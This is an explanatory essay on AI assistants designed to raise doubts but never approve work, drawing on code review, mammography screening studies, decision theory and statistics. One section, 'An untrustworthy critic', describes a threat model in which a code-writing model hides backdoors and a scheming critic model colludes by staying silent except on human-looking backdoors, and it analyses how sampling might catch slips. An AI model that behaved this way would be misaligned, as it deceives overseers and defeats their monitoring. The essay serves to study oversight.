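# AI assistants that can raise doubts but never settle them

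## What is an assistant that can only raise doubts?

One-directional assistance is help from an AI system that may give a person reasons to look harder at something but may not approve, clear or score it, or decide anything else about it. The thing under review might be a change to a computer program, a radiologist's reading of an X-ray or a scientific manuscript. The system can raise doubts by asking questions about it, suggesting a rival explanation or pointing to a place that looks wrong. A person does the checking, makes the decision and may dismiss any doubt.

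The arrangement appeals most where people have more to check than they can check well. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and that its customers' developers often skimmed proposed changes they should have read closely. An AI that approved changes would shorten the review queue, but it would also let bad changes through when it made mistakes. An assistant that can't approve changes can't do that, at least not directly.

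### Three forms of doubt

Code review illustrates the forms well. Many software teams keep their shared code on a platform such as GitHub. A programmer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would change, and a colleague reviews it before the change goes in. Suppose a programmer wants to speed up an online shop by storing each customer's discount for an hour instead of looking it up at every purchase, as the code does now.

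An assistant could ask the colleague what happens to a customer whose discount expires during that hour. It may be harmless, since the shop may not mind honouring an old discount for forty minutes, but the colleague has to think about it to find out.

The assistant could also offer a counterhypothesis, a rival explanation or option for the reviewer to consider. For example, it might suggest that the shop is slow because its database lacks an index, and that adding one would make the stored discounts unnecessary.

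The assistant could also raise a flag, which marks a specific item or passage as possibly wrong. For example, it could flag line 42 of the new code because that line stores each discount under the customer's name, so two customers called Maria Silva would share a discount.

The reviewer can settle the flag on line 42 by reading the line. The flag is a checkable doubt, meaning one specific enough that a person can find out with modest effort whether it is right. Whether a doubt is checkable does not depend on its form. The counterhypothesis about the index can be checked by timing a single database query, but a flag that colours a line red without giving a reason may take the reviewer half an hour, and nobody can ever settle the question "Have you thought about security?"

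### What the design rules out

An output counts as a doubt if none of its possible values would give the reviewer a reason to check less. A verdict such as "safe to merge" fails this test, and so does a formal approval. A risk score also fails, because if nine out of ten means "look carefully", one out of ten means "don't bother". A ranking by risk fails too, because the items at the bottom get the least attention.

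The message "no problems found" is in practice a clearance, a signal that an item needs no further checking. This is easier to overlook because the message reads like a plain account of a search. The strict design leaves the message out, but a reviewer can still notice silence, the case in which the assistant raises no doubt about an item.

American medical regulation makes nearly the same distinction. In a 2020 Federal Register order, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined a class of image analysers that mark parts of a scan to direct a clinician's attention, and it excluded devices for triage or for recommending a diagnosis. A commenter had asked about software that marks an image, gives a numerical measure of disease risk, or suggests an order for a radiologist's reading list. The FDA replied that the marks probably belonged in the class, but it assigned risk measures to diagnostic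 software and reading order to triage software, each with its own rules. The FDA sorted the devices by intended use and made no argument about false reassurance, but it too separated marks from scores and rankings.

Existing products tend to keep most of the restrictions and break one or two. According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review* comments on the lines where it found a problem and always finishes with a neutral status, so it neither approves nor blocks a change. It still doesn't meet the strict definition, because it ranks its findings by severity and displays a notice when it detects no issues.

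The same documentation explains how a team can have its own automation read the severity counts and hold back changes based on them. The team's software then treats a lack of serious findings as clearance, even though the model's output is the same as before. Teams also have to choose a default action for items with unresolved doubts. If an open flag automatically stops a change, the assistant is making a decision, even if only a temporary one. One-directionality is therefore a property of the whole workflow, and nobody can establish it by reading the model's comments alone.

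Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, shows how a tool that raises doubts can begin to settle them. By default, according to GitHub, it leaves a "Comment" review, which does not count towards a project's required approvals. On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that every Copilot review would also assess whether the change was ready to approve, and that administrators could let Copilot's approval count. Approval is off by default, but the assessment always appears, so a human reviewer who wants only doubts now gets a verdict as well.

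For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added one AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The system that wrote them was almost an assistant that can only raise doubts. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the reviews as free of scores and recommendations, and the AI replaced no human reviewer. But each review also listed the paper's strengths in detail, so it could reassure as well as raise doubts.

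### Answers, drafts and debates

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) observes that most AI help for decisions takes the form of a recommendation, and proposes a system that supports the user's own reasoning. In *Critiquing systems for decision support* (2006), the Canadian defence researcher Irandoust distinguished expert systems from critiquing systems by their inputs. An expert system takes a description of the problem and computes a solution, which the user has to accept or reject despite having had no part in making it and may not fully understand. A critiquing system also takes the user's own solution and returns a critique of it, so the user must already have a view.

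In a third arrangement, the AI drafts the decision and a person signs it. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) describes Google's g-AMIE, which interviews a patient and drafts a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message for a physician to edit and approve. Formally, the person makes the final decision here too. But if a tired person approves the draft without checking it, the AI's answer takes effect, whereas if they ignore a doubt raised by an assistant, their own answer stands, whether or not it is right.

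Debate, a proposal from AI safety research, comes closer to an assistant that can only raise doubts. Two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. One raises doubts about the work, but the other defends it, and a persuasive defence gives the judge a reason to stop checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of help for human raters. When the model's own judgement was correct, most kinds made raters significantly more accurate than they were unaided, but debate did not. The comparison does not show how raters would have done with the attack alone.

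### Where the idea came from

Several fields arrived at this kind of assistant separately, and for different reasons.

In radiology, the reason for such an assistant was that radiologists miss signs of cancer. The FDA (1998) estimated that for every 80 breast cancers that routine screening detected, another 20 went unnoticed until later, and that radiologists had overlooked the signs in about half of those 20. ImageChecker, a machine for reading mammograms, targeted these overlooked cancers. The FDA approved it on 26 June 1998, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. The radiologist first read the films in the usual way, then switched on the machine and went back to the areas it had marked.

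A similar device, Second Look, followed in 2002. FDA's *Second Look™* summary warns radiologists not to drop a suspicion because the device left the area unmarked, and to remember that most marks do not indicate cancer.

Medicine also produced the first critiquing programs. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) presented ATTENDING, which took an anaesthetist's plan and discussed its risks and trade-offs. Miller's motives were partly social and legal, because a program that worked out its own plan would in effect tell physicians how to practise. Irandoust later added the technical argument that a critic can be useful even with patchy knowledge of its field, because it does not have to produce a complete solution.

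Groups of people have long used a similar role. In 1587 the Catholic Church established the office of the devil's advocate, a canon lawyer who argued against each candidate for sainthood. The modern case for such a role owes much to *Groupthink*, in which the psychologist Irving Janis studied the advisers behind the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Arthur Schlesinger, one of President Kennedy's advisers, set out strong objections in a memorandum but then kept quiet in the meetings. Janis argued that the others took silence for agreement. If someone is appointed to object, no other member has to risk the group's disapproval by doing so.

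Recent experiments give this role to a language model. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups choose among applicants, and the model is instructed to state the current consensus, pick a rival candidate and give strong reasons for that rival in at most 75 words. It must not invent facts or say which qualities matter most. This is almost purely a counterhypothesis, although giving strong reasons for one candidate comes close to recommending them. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant reported feeling less alone once a model was objecting too. Another saw no point in the extra effort if the group would decide the same way anyway. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued that assigned dissent improves group decisions much less than sincere dissent and can even entrench people in their views, which raises a concern about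 AIs that object on instruction.

AI safety researchers began studying critics through their work on scalable oversight, the search for ways to help people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to find faults in summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story about a king called Steve in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the story was set in the video game Minecraft, which a reader could quickly confirm from the text. The method assumes that verifying a fault is easier than finding it, which cases like this make plausible.

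Saunders and colleagues also separated critique from two related tasks, giving a yes-or-no judgement on whether an answer has flaws and rewriting the answer. When they asked for a critique, they forced the model to give one even if the answer was perfect. A critic run this way can never clear an answer by offering no criticism, and it raises a false alarm about every sound answer. The researchers noted that the yes-or-no judgement could be used to decide when to ask for a critique. The absence of a critique would then mean that the model had judged the answer free of flaws.

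The broadest version comes from Sarkar (2024) at Microsoft Research, whose paper *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* calls for AI that acts as a "provocateur". It would ask where the user's arguments are weak, what the user has assumed, and whether the task is worth doing, rather than write the report or code itself. Sarkar wants users to think better, which is far harder to measure than the radiologists' goal of missing fewer tumours. Sarkar also concedes that constant criticism would frustrate people, and leaves open how many provocations to show and how often.

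### Counting true flags and false alarms

How often the assistant's doubts are right depends on its quality and on the base rate, which is the share of items that are flawed before anyone checks. Suppose a team has 1,000 proposed changes to review and 10 are flawed, a base rate of 1%. The assistant flags 9 of those 10, so its recall, the share of real flaws that it flags, is 90%. It also raises about 50 false alarms by flagging 5% of the 990 sound changes.

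| | Flag | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound changes | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| All changes | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that point to a real flaw. Here it is 9 out of about 59, or roughly 15%. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If 10 of 1,000 code changes are flawed, an assistant that catches 90% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will be wrong in most of its flags, because sound changes outnumber flawed ones by 99 to 1. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on this base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 changes were flawed, the same assistant would raise 90 true flags and 45 false ones, and its precision would rise to 67%. If only one were flawed, its precision would fall below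 2%. A team that moves a tool from messy code to careful code will therefore see its precision fall even though the tool hasn't changed. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may also stop responding to the true ones, which is called alarm fatigue.

High precision is therefore a strong assumption when flaws are rare. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated an assistant that flags possible errors in American food-aid payments, and assumed that 80% of its flags were correct. To reach 80% in the 1,000-item example without losing recall, the assistant could raise only about two false alarms among the 990 sound changes, a rate of 0.2% instead of the example's 5%. Errors in benefit payments may well be more common than 1%, which would make 80% easier to reach.

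The simulation also accounts for errors the assistant can't detect and flagged errors that reviewers don't fix, as any estimate of benefit must. The assistant can detect only errors visible in what the applicant reported, so a recall of 90% on detectable errors would be lower on all errors. The simulation also assumes that human reviewers fix 80% of the correctly flagged errors they look at. Out of 100 flags, 80 point to real errors and 64 lead to corrections. At the same rate, the 9 true flags in the example would lead to about 7 corrections.

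The absence of a flag is also informative. Of the roughly 941 changes the assistant did not flag, one is flawed, so an unflagged change has about a 0.1% chance of being flawed, compared with 1% before the assistant looked. A reviewer who knows these figures has a sound statistical reason to spend less time on unflagged changes, even though the assistant has not approved any of them.

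## Why might help that only adds scrutiny be safe?

The argument that one-directional assistance is safe compares a person who has the assistant with the same person working alone. It doesn't assume that the assistant is usually right, or even that its developers meant well. It rests on four premises:

1. The person checks every item at least as hard as they would have without the assistant.
2. The person can check each doubt, and drops the ones that turn out to be wrong.
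3. Dealing with the doubts does not use up attention that the person needs for the rest of the work.
4. The default action for an item with an unresolved doubt does no harm.

If all four hold, even the worst possible assistant leaves the person no worse off than having none.

Suppose the reviewer with 1,000 code changes, 10 of them flawed, would catch 6 of the 10 alone. The worst assistant flags only sound changes. The reviewer still reads all the changes as closely as before, so they still catch the 6. They also look into each false alarm and dismiss it, which does no significant harm because they have attention to spare and the sound changes can safely wait. An assistant that flags even one of the four flaws the reviewer would have missed raises the total to 7.

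All four premises are claims about people and workplaces, and any of them can fail. A reviewer who treats silence as approval breaks the first, and since unflagged changes really are less likely to be flawed, the temptation is reasonable. Suppose the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30% of the flaws in unflagged changes instead of 60%. With the worst assistant, they now catch 3 flaws instead of 6. With an assistant that has 90% recall, they catch the 9 flagged flaws and have a 30% chance of catching the tenth, which is far better than 6. If the reviewer confirms every true flag, then:

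share of flaws caught = recall + (1 − recall) × catch rate on unflagged flaws

A reviewer whose own catch rate falls to 30% beats the original 60% only if the assistant's recall is above about 43%. A reviewer who relaxes therefore loses the guarantee and relies on the assistant being good enough.

The other premises fail in more familiar ways. A doubt that nobody can check may lead the reviewer to abandon a correct decision, and even true doubts can mislead if the assistant raises them about only one of two options. Fifty false alarms at ten minutes each take more than eight hours, and a reviewer who has dealt with forty of them may not read the other ten. Delay does little harm if a change adds a colour scheme, but it can do a lot if the change fixes a security flaw that thieves are already using to steal card numbers.

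### Good's theorem

A theorem in decision theory, the study of rational choice, seems to show that help that only adds scrutiny is safe. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967 in "On the Principle of Total Evidence". As Torsell (2024) summarises the result in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell also points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

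The proof is short. The expected utility (EU) of an act is the value of each of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability and added up. Someone who must decide now picks the act with the highest expected utility. Someone who sees a piece of evidence first can pick the best act for each result, e, that the evidence might show. Good compared the two:

max over acts of [sum over e of P(e) × EU(act given e)] ≤ sum over e of P(e) × [max over acts of EU(act given e)]

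The left side is the value of deciding now, and the right side is the value of looking first. The right side can't be smaller, because a person who has looked can still choose the act they would have chosen without looking. It is larger if there is any chance that the evidence will make a different act better.

Suppose that merging a sound code change gains 1 point, merging a flawed one loses 50, and sending a change back scores 0. If 1% of changes are flawed, merging yields 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 points on average, so a reviewer who can't look any closer should merge everything. The assistant from the earlier example catches 90% of flawed changes and falsely flags 5% of sound ones. A change it flags has a 15% chance of being flawed, which is too high at these stakes, so the reviewer sends it back and merges the rest, raising the average to about 0.89. If the assistant instead flagged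 5% of all changes at random, and the reviewer knew this, the reviewer would ignore the flags and the average would stay at 0.49.

But the reviewer has to know how reliable the assistant is. Suppose they believe the 90% recall figure, but the assistant actually flags 5% of the sound changes and none of the flawed ones. They send back the flagged sound changes, merge all the flawed ones, and end up with 0.44 points, less than the 0.49 they would have had alone. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about the value the reviewer expects given their own beliefs, and this reviewer expected 0.89. Premise 2 of the safety argument guards against this loss, because a reviewer who checked each flag at no cost would have found every one to be false, merged everything and returned to 0.49.

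Good also assumed that collecting the evidence takes no time or other resources and doesn't change the events that determine the outcome. A doubt that takes an hour to resolve violates the first assumption, and a doubt that delays a patient's treatment may violate the second. He further assumed that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and updates beliefs by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives once some fact is certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) showed that the result still holds for uncertain evidence if people revise their beliefs by a rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. This matters for assistants because a reviewer is often unsure whether a flag is correct.

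But the theorem applies to a risk score, a ranking or an approval just as it does to a doubt, as long as the person knows how far to trust the output. Good's ideal reasoner would never want an assistant to withhold a free verdict. So the case for withholding verdicts depends on how real people differ from that reasoner. They rarely know an assistant's error rates, and they don't weigh its outputs exactly. The four-premise argument doesn't require anyone to know the error rates, because the person checks each doubt directly instead of deciding how much to trust it.

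### Finding a flaw and verifying one

Premise 2 is plausible because verifying a flaw often takes much less work than finding it. A programmer may spend a day tracking down the shared-discount bug, but a colleague can confirm it in a minute once someone points to line 42. Saunders and colleagues use bugs in code as their example, and they also support the claim with an analogy to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work different problems require.

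One task they trained critics on was 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, and the task is to set every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one condition met. One clause in their example can be read as "g is true, or f is false, or d is true". If a proposed solution has g false, f true and d false, the critic only has to name that clause. A person can then confirm the flaw by looking up three values, however long the formula is.

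Anyone could find the broken clause by going through the list, though it would be tedious. The gap between finding a flaw and checking it is much wider if someone claims that a formula has no solution. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 possible settings, and nobody has found an efficient method that works for every formula. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question. But if a critic finds a single setting that works, anyone can confirm that the claim is false by going through the clauses once.

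Complexity theorists put a yes-or-no problem in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a work contains a flaw resembles such a problem if each possible flaw has a short explanation that a person can check. There is usually no short proof that a work is free of flaws, because the proof would have to rule out every possible flaw. By this analogy, an assistant can show its evidence for a doubt but seldom for an approval, so an assistant that raises only doubts makes only the kind of claim that a person can hope to check.

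How well the analogy applies depends on the kind of work. Saunders and colleagues chose their artificial tasks partly because critiques of the answers were easier to evaluate than the answers themselves, so we can't infer from them how common that property is. Some real flaws have no short explanation. For example, confirming that an experiment overlooked an important alternative cause may require another experiment.

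False doubts can also take longer to settle than true ones. An assistant might warn that a program will crash when two customers pay at the same instant. A single crash in a test would prove the warning true, but if it is false, the reviewer may have to think through every possible timing before dismissing it. Few real tasks are like 3-SAT, where a person can refute a false critique with the same three lookups that would confirm a true one.

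### A test that can never say yes

The Miller–Rabin test, a well-understood procedure in number theory, raises doubts and never settles them. It checks a large odd number n for evidence that n is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers. It can prove that n is composite but not that n is prime.

The tester writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd, and picks a number a, called the base, between 2 and n − 2. The tester then raises a to the power d, divides by n and keeps the remainder. The number n passes if this remainder is 1 or n − 1, or if squaring it up to s − 1 times, keeping the remainder after dividing by n each time, produces n − 1. Every prime passes for every base, so a single failure proves that n is composite. Primes always pass because, when n is prime, a to the power n − 1 leaves remainder 1, and the only remainders whose square leaves 1 are 1 and n − 1.

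Many people mistake 91 for a prime. Since 90 = 2 × 45, the tester only needs the remainder when a^45 is divided by 91, where a is the chosen base. With base 2, the remainder is 57. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90, so 91 is composite. Anyone can repeat the calculation, which makes this a checkable doubt, although it doesn't reveal the factors, 7 and 13. With base 10, however, the remainder is 90, so 91 passes the test.

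The composite number 91 passes the test with only 16 of its 88 possible bases. Any odd composite number larger than 9 passes with at most a quarter of its bases. If a tester picks k bases at random and independently, the chance that a composite number passes every time is at most 4^−k. That is at most 1 in 1,024 for five tests and less than one in a trillion for twenty. The chance that a number which has passed is composite also depends on the base rate of composites among the numbers tested. After enough random tests, the lack of any objection is very good evidence that a number is prime, even though no single test can confirm it.

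The bound depends on choosing the bases at random. Someone who wants 91 to look prime, and who can pick the bases, can offer 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. The number passes with all five, and a tester who trusts the bound believes the chance of this was below 0.1%. Randomness also protects against whoever supplies the number. The composite number 3,215,031,751 passes with bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, so a tester who always used those four would accept it every time. Similarly, a hundred checks by an AI critic mean little if the critic decides where to look, or if the author of the work knows in advance what the critic will look for.

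### An untrustworthy critic

No theorem guarantees that a language model has some minimum chance of finding a flaw. Models might also learn to hide flaws. Saunders and colleagues warned that if human evaluators check carelessly, training could produce a model whose answers look good but are wrong in ways that exploit human biases. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger has examined an even worse case, in which the model that writes the code and the critic that reviews it both work against their overseer.

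On difficult tasks, the first model hides a backdoor (a secret way in for an attacker) in its code. The overseer can't spot the backdoor by reading the code but can confirm a correct explanation of it. The overseer has trained the critic on simple tasks with backdoors written by people. A scheming critic can do well in that training by exposing backdoors that look written by people, then keep quiet about the others, and the overseer learns nothing unless one of the models slips up.

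But models usually produce their outputs partly at random, so the same request can lead to different answers. If the writer slips up and produces clean code 1% of the time, this is no use to the overseer, who can't tell which code is clean. If the critic slips up and explains the backdoor in 1% of its samples, the overseer can request many critiques of the same piece of code and check each explanation. The chance that at least one of k independent samples exposes the backdoor is:

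1 − 0.99^k

The chance that at least one sample contains the explanation is about 95% with 300 samples and 99% with 459. On average, only three of the 300 would contain it, but one is enough because the overseer can check it and doesn't have to go by what most samples say.

This works only if the 1% applies to the flaw at hand. A critic that always explains one backdoor in a hundred and never mentions the other ninety-nine also has an average rate of 1%, but asking it about the same code 300 times gives the same answer every time. The overseer also doesn't know the rate in advance. At 0.1%, 300 samples would expose the backdoor only about 26% of the time, and reaching 95% would take almost 3,000. So finding nothing in 300 samples is much weaker evidence that code is safe than passing five random Miller–Rabin tests is that a number is prime, because mathematicians have proved how often a Miller–Rabin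 test catches a composite number.

False alarms give the overseer more work and can also make the search unreliable. Suppose that 5% of the 300 samples for each piece of code describe a backdoor that doesn't exist. The overseer then has about 15 false explanations to investigate per piece, and about 15,000 for a batch of 1,000 pieces, although many may repeat one another. If the overseer recognises them all as false, they only add work. But if 1% of the samples contain a false explanation that convinces the overseer, the overseer will condemn clean code about 95% of the time, as often as the samples expose a real backdoor. Even at 0.1%, the overseer will condemn about a quarter of all clean code. Convincing false alarms therefore have to be far rarer than samples in which the critic slips up and reveals a real backdoor. Roger's condition is that there aren't too many of them. He adds that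 the method might be very expensive, but that there may be safe ways to train its results into a cheaper system.

The method fails against a fully consistent critic, because if the chance of naming the backdoor is exactly zero, a million samples reveal no more than one. Roger notes that a scheming critic would do best to be this consistent even when it is unsure whether a backdoor is man-made, by setting a threshold for how likely that is and never naming a backdoor that falls below it. He thinks language models are unlikely to be so consistent in practice, partly because occasional slips hardly affect their training scores. But they gain control if they can reread their critiques and discard some before a person sees them. Roger recommends that overseers be able to read everything the critic writes, including its discarded drafts.

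### Why not let the model judge?

An overseer has less reason to do without an AI's verdicts if they are good, but on some kinds of work they still aren't. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers had scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and the benchmark consists of 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

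Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. The other models were not clearly better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41%. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so general progress in AI had evidently not fixed the problem.

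Some of the mistakes had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

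The human figure also needs care, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The safety argument is that the person will do no worse than they would have alone, which offers limited reassurance here because a lone researcher may not judge these proposals very well.

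Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them run a series of experiments, seeing each result before designing the next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score on each problem with less than half the computing power. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

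These results suggest that a model may be good at finding specific faults but poor at telling which ones matter. It could report that a proposal has a small sample, an unclear second step and no plan for a negative result, but have little idea which of these would make the project fail. TASTE doesn't test this directly, since models had to choose between whole proposals. But a model that can't tell a strong proposal from a weak one probably can't reliably tell a fatal objection from a minor one.

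In the four-premise argument, the person makes that judgement, which works if they can look at every doubt. But suppose a proposal has 20 real faults, 2 of them serious, and the researcher has time to consider 5. If the assistant picks 5 at random, they will include at least one serious fault about 45% of the time, and both about 5% of the time. All five doubts would be true and checkable, yet in more than half of cases the researcher would spend the available time on minor faults.

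## Does silence act as approval?

An assistant that flags some items also changes what a reasonable person should believe about the rest. In the example of 1,000 code changes, the lack of a flag lowered the chance of a flaw from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 941. No design can avoid this effect, because if a flag is evidence of a flaw, the lack of one is evidence that an item is sound.

But 1 in 941 is an average over every kind of flaw. Suppose all 10 flawed changes break a privacy rule that the assistant can't recognise, while it still raises about 50 false alarms about sound changes. The roughly 950 unflagged changes then include all 10 flaws, so each has about a 1 in 95 chance of being flawed, slightly higher than before the assistant checked. A reviewer who relied on the average would underestimate the risk by a factor of about ten and couldn't tell this from the screen.

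An assistant that raises many false alarms can make silence more informative than a flag. Suppose a device marks 90% of the mammograms that show cancer and 70% of those that don't. A mark multiplies the odds of cancer by only about 1.3 (90/70), while the absence of a mark cuts the odds to a third of what they were (10/30). A radiologist who uses this device for a few months will learn to give marks little weight and to feel reassured when there are none.

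### Cancers that the computer missed

Early breast-screening software worked under roughly these conditions. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied people who read mammograms with ImageChecker, which the FDA approved in 1998. Earlier evaluations had found that it marked around 90% of cancers, but it also placed about two marks per patient, many of them false.

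Twenty readers from British screening centres looked at mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and decided whether to call each woman back for tests. They used a device that marks possible cancers, but Alberdi and colleagues had chosen the cases so that it failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on the other 9. The readers didn't know this. They had used the device in an earlier trial, where it missed roughly a third of the cancers. Another 19 readers then judged the same films without the device.

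| Correct decisions | With the device | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The biggest gap, 25 percentage points, is on the cancers without any marks. Part of it may come from differences between the two groups of readers. Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after the first had done surprisingly badly, so they could not assign people at random. The unaided readers also did nine points better on the cancers that the device marked correctly, though that difference could be chance. If all nine points reflect a difference between the groups, subtracting them from the 25 leaves a gap of 16 points.

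Six of the cancers were also probably invisible on film, according to experienced readers who knew where the tumours were. When those six are excluded, readers called back 33% of the unmarked cancers with the device and 54% without it, but that comparison includes only five unmarked cancers.

Some readers did not notice that the device was failing. Ten readers in the first group returned a questionnaire, and four thought the device had missed the usual share of cancers. Five said its marks were more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

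In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested the same readers with and without AI, which avoided the problem of comparing different people. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Ten readers from Britain's public screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers for which they called the woman back) fell from 71% to 39%, or from 10 cancers to 5 or 6.

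Every reader worked without the AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the AI's effect from the effect of reading the cases a second time. When the AI had falsely marked healthy women's mammograms, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly did not call back, rose from 21% to 39%. Some of the drop in sensitivity may therefore reflect a general reluctance to call women back in the second round. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the readers also had little experience of working with AI, and the study tested only one company's software.

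Surprisingly, the false marks made readers less suspicious, possibly because this AI showed a score with each mark, and a low score can reassure. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for further tests when they read it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. An assistant that could only raise doubts would have had to leave out the scores.

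### Looking less, or believing less

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when they read unaided. This suggests a less thorough search, but a drop of about 6% looks too small to explain why readers missed twice as many of these cancers. Readers may have failed to look at the one spot that mattered, which an average might not show. Or they may have seen the tumour and dismissed it.

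In a later handbook chapter, *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues think readers make both kinds of mistake. A complacent reader may stop searching too soon, and another may notice an ambiguous patch but dismiss it because the device has not marked it. A reader may also make a more lenient first decision because the marks are still to come, so the device changes the outcome without changing the reader's mind. ImageChecker carried much the same warning as Second Look against dismissing unmarked findings, but such a warning only works if readers know when they are dismissing a finding for lack of a mark.

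A narrower search isn't always worse. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI support. With the AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the region that contained the tumour. Their accuracy, measured as the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case (the area under the curve), rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 82% to 87% and specificity from 89% to 91%, but either change could be due to chance.

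These results are compatible with the fall from 71% to 39%. Gommers and colleagues averaged over all the cancers in their set, while Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cancers that the AI missed and reported on those separately. Spending less time on the rest of the breast does little harm when the AI draws attention to the right place, but when the AI is wrong, the tumour is in the part that gets less attention.

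The AI that Gommers and colleagues tested also gave scores from 1 to 100. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers says that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. Some of the benefit may have come from these low scores, which an assistant that can only raise doubts would not give. The effect on gaze may also vary with the type of image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers took longer when they saw the CAD marks, and their gaze changed differently from that of the mammogram readers.

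Benefits and harms can cancel out in an average. In the trial before Alberdi's experiment, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without ImageChecker, and the device made no significant difference overall. Alberdi and colleagues later went through 5,839 of the readers' reports on the cancers. Readers with the device were more likely to spot the tumours it marked and less likely to spot the ones it didn't. The device seemed to hurt mainly the performance of the most skilled readers, who could otherwise have found difficult cancers that it missed.

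In routine use, such devices brought little benefit to offset this. The chapter describes a study by Fenton and colleagues of more than 200,000 women at 43 screening centres. Radiologists using the devices called back and biopsied more women but found hardly any more cancers.

### When help becomes harm

If people relax in this way, an assistant helps overall only if it flags enough of the flaws. Suppose, purely for illustration, that readers catch 71% of all flaws unaided. With an assistant, they catch 90% of the flaws it flags and 39% of those it doesn't. The 71% and 39% are borrowed from Taib and colleagues, who measured both on cancers that the AI missed, and the 90% is a guess. Then:

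share of flaws caught = recall × 90% + (1 − recall) × 39%

Readers using the assistant catch the same 71% of flaws as they would unaided when the assistant's recall is (71 − 39) ÷ (90 − 39), or about 63%. Out of 100 flaws, the assistant then flags 63, and readers catch 57 of those plus 14 of the 37 it doesn't flag, for a total of 71. They would catch about 85 if recall were 90%, and about 59 if it were 40%, which is 12 fewer than they would alone.

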